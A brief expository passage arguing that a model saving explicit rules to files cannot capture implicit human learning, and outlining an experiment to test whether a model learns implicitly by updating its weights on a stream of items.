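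A model can save a rule to a file only after putting it into words or code, and people cannot put their implicit knowledge into either, so saving files cannot be equivalent to all of human learning. To find out whether a model can also learn implicitly, researchers would have to update its connections while it reads a stream of items, remove the stream and any notes, and then test it on new items.
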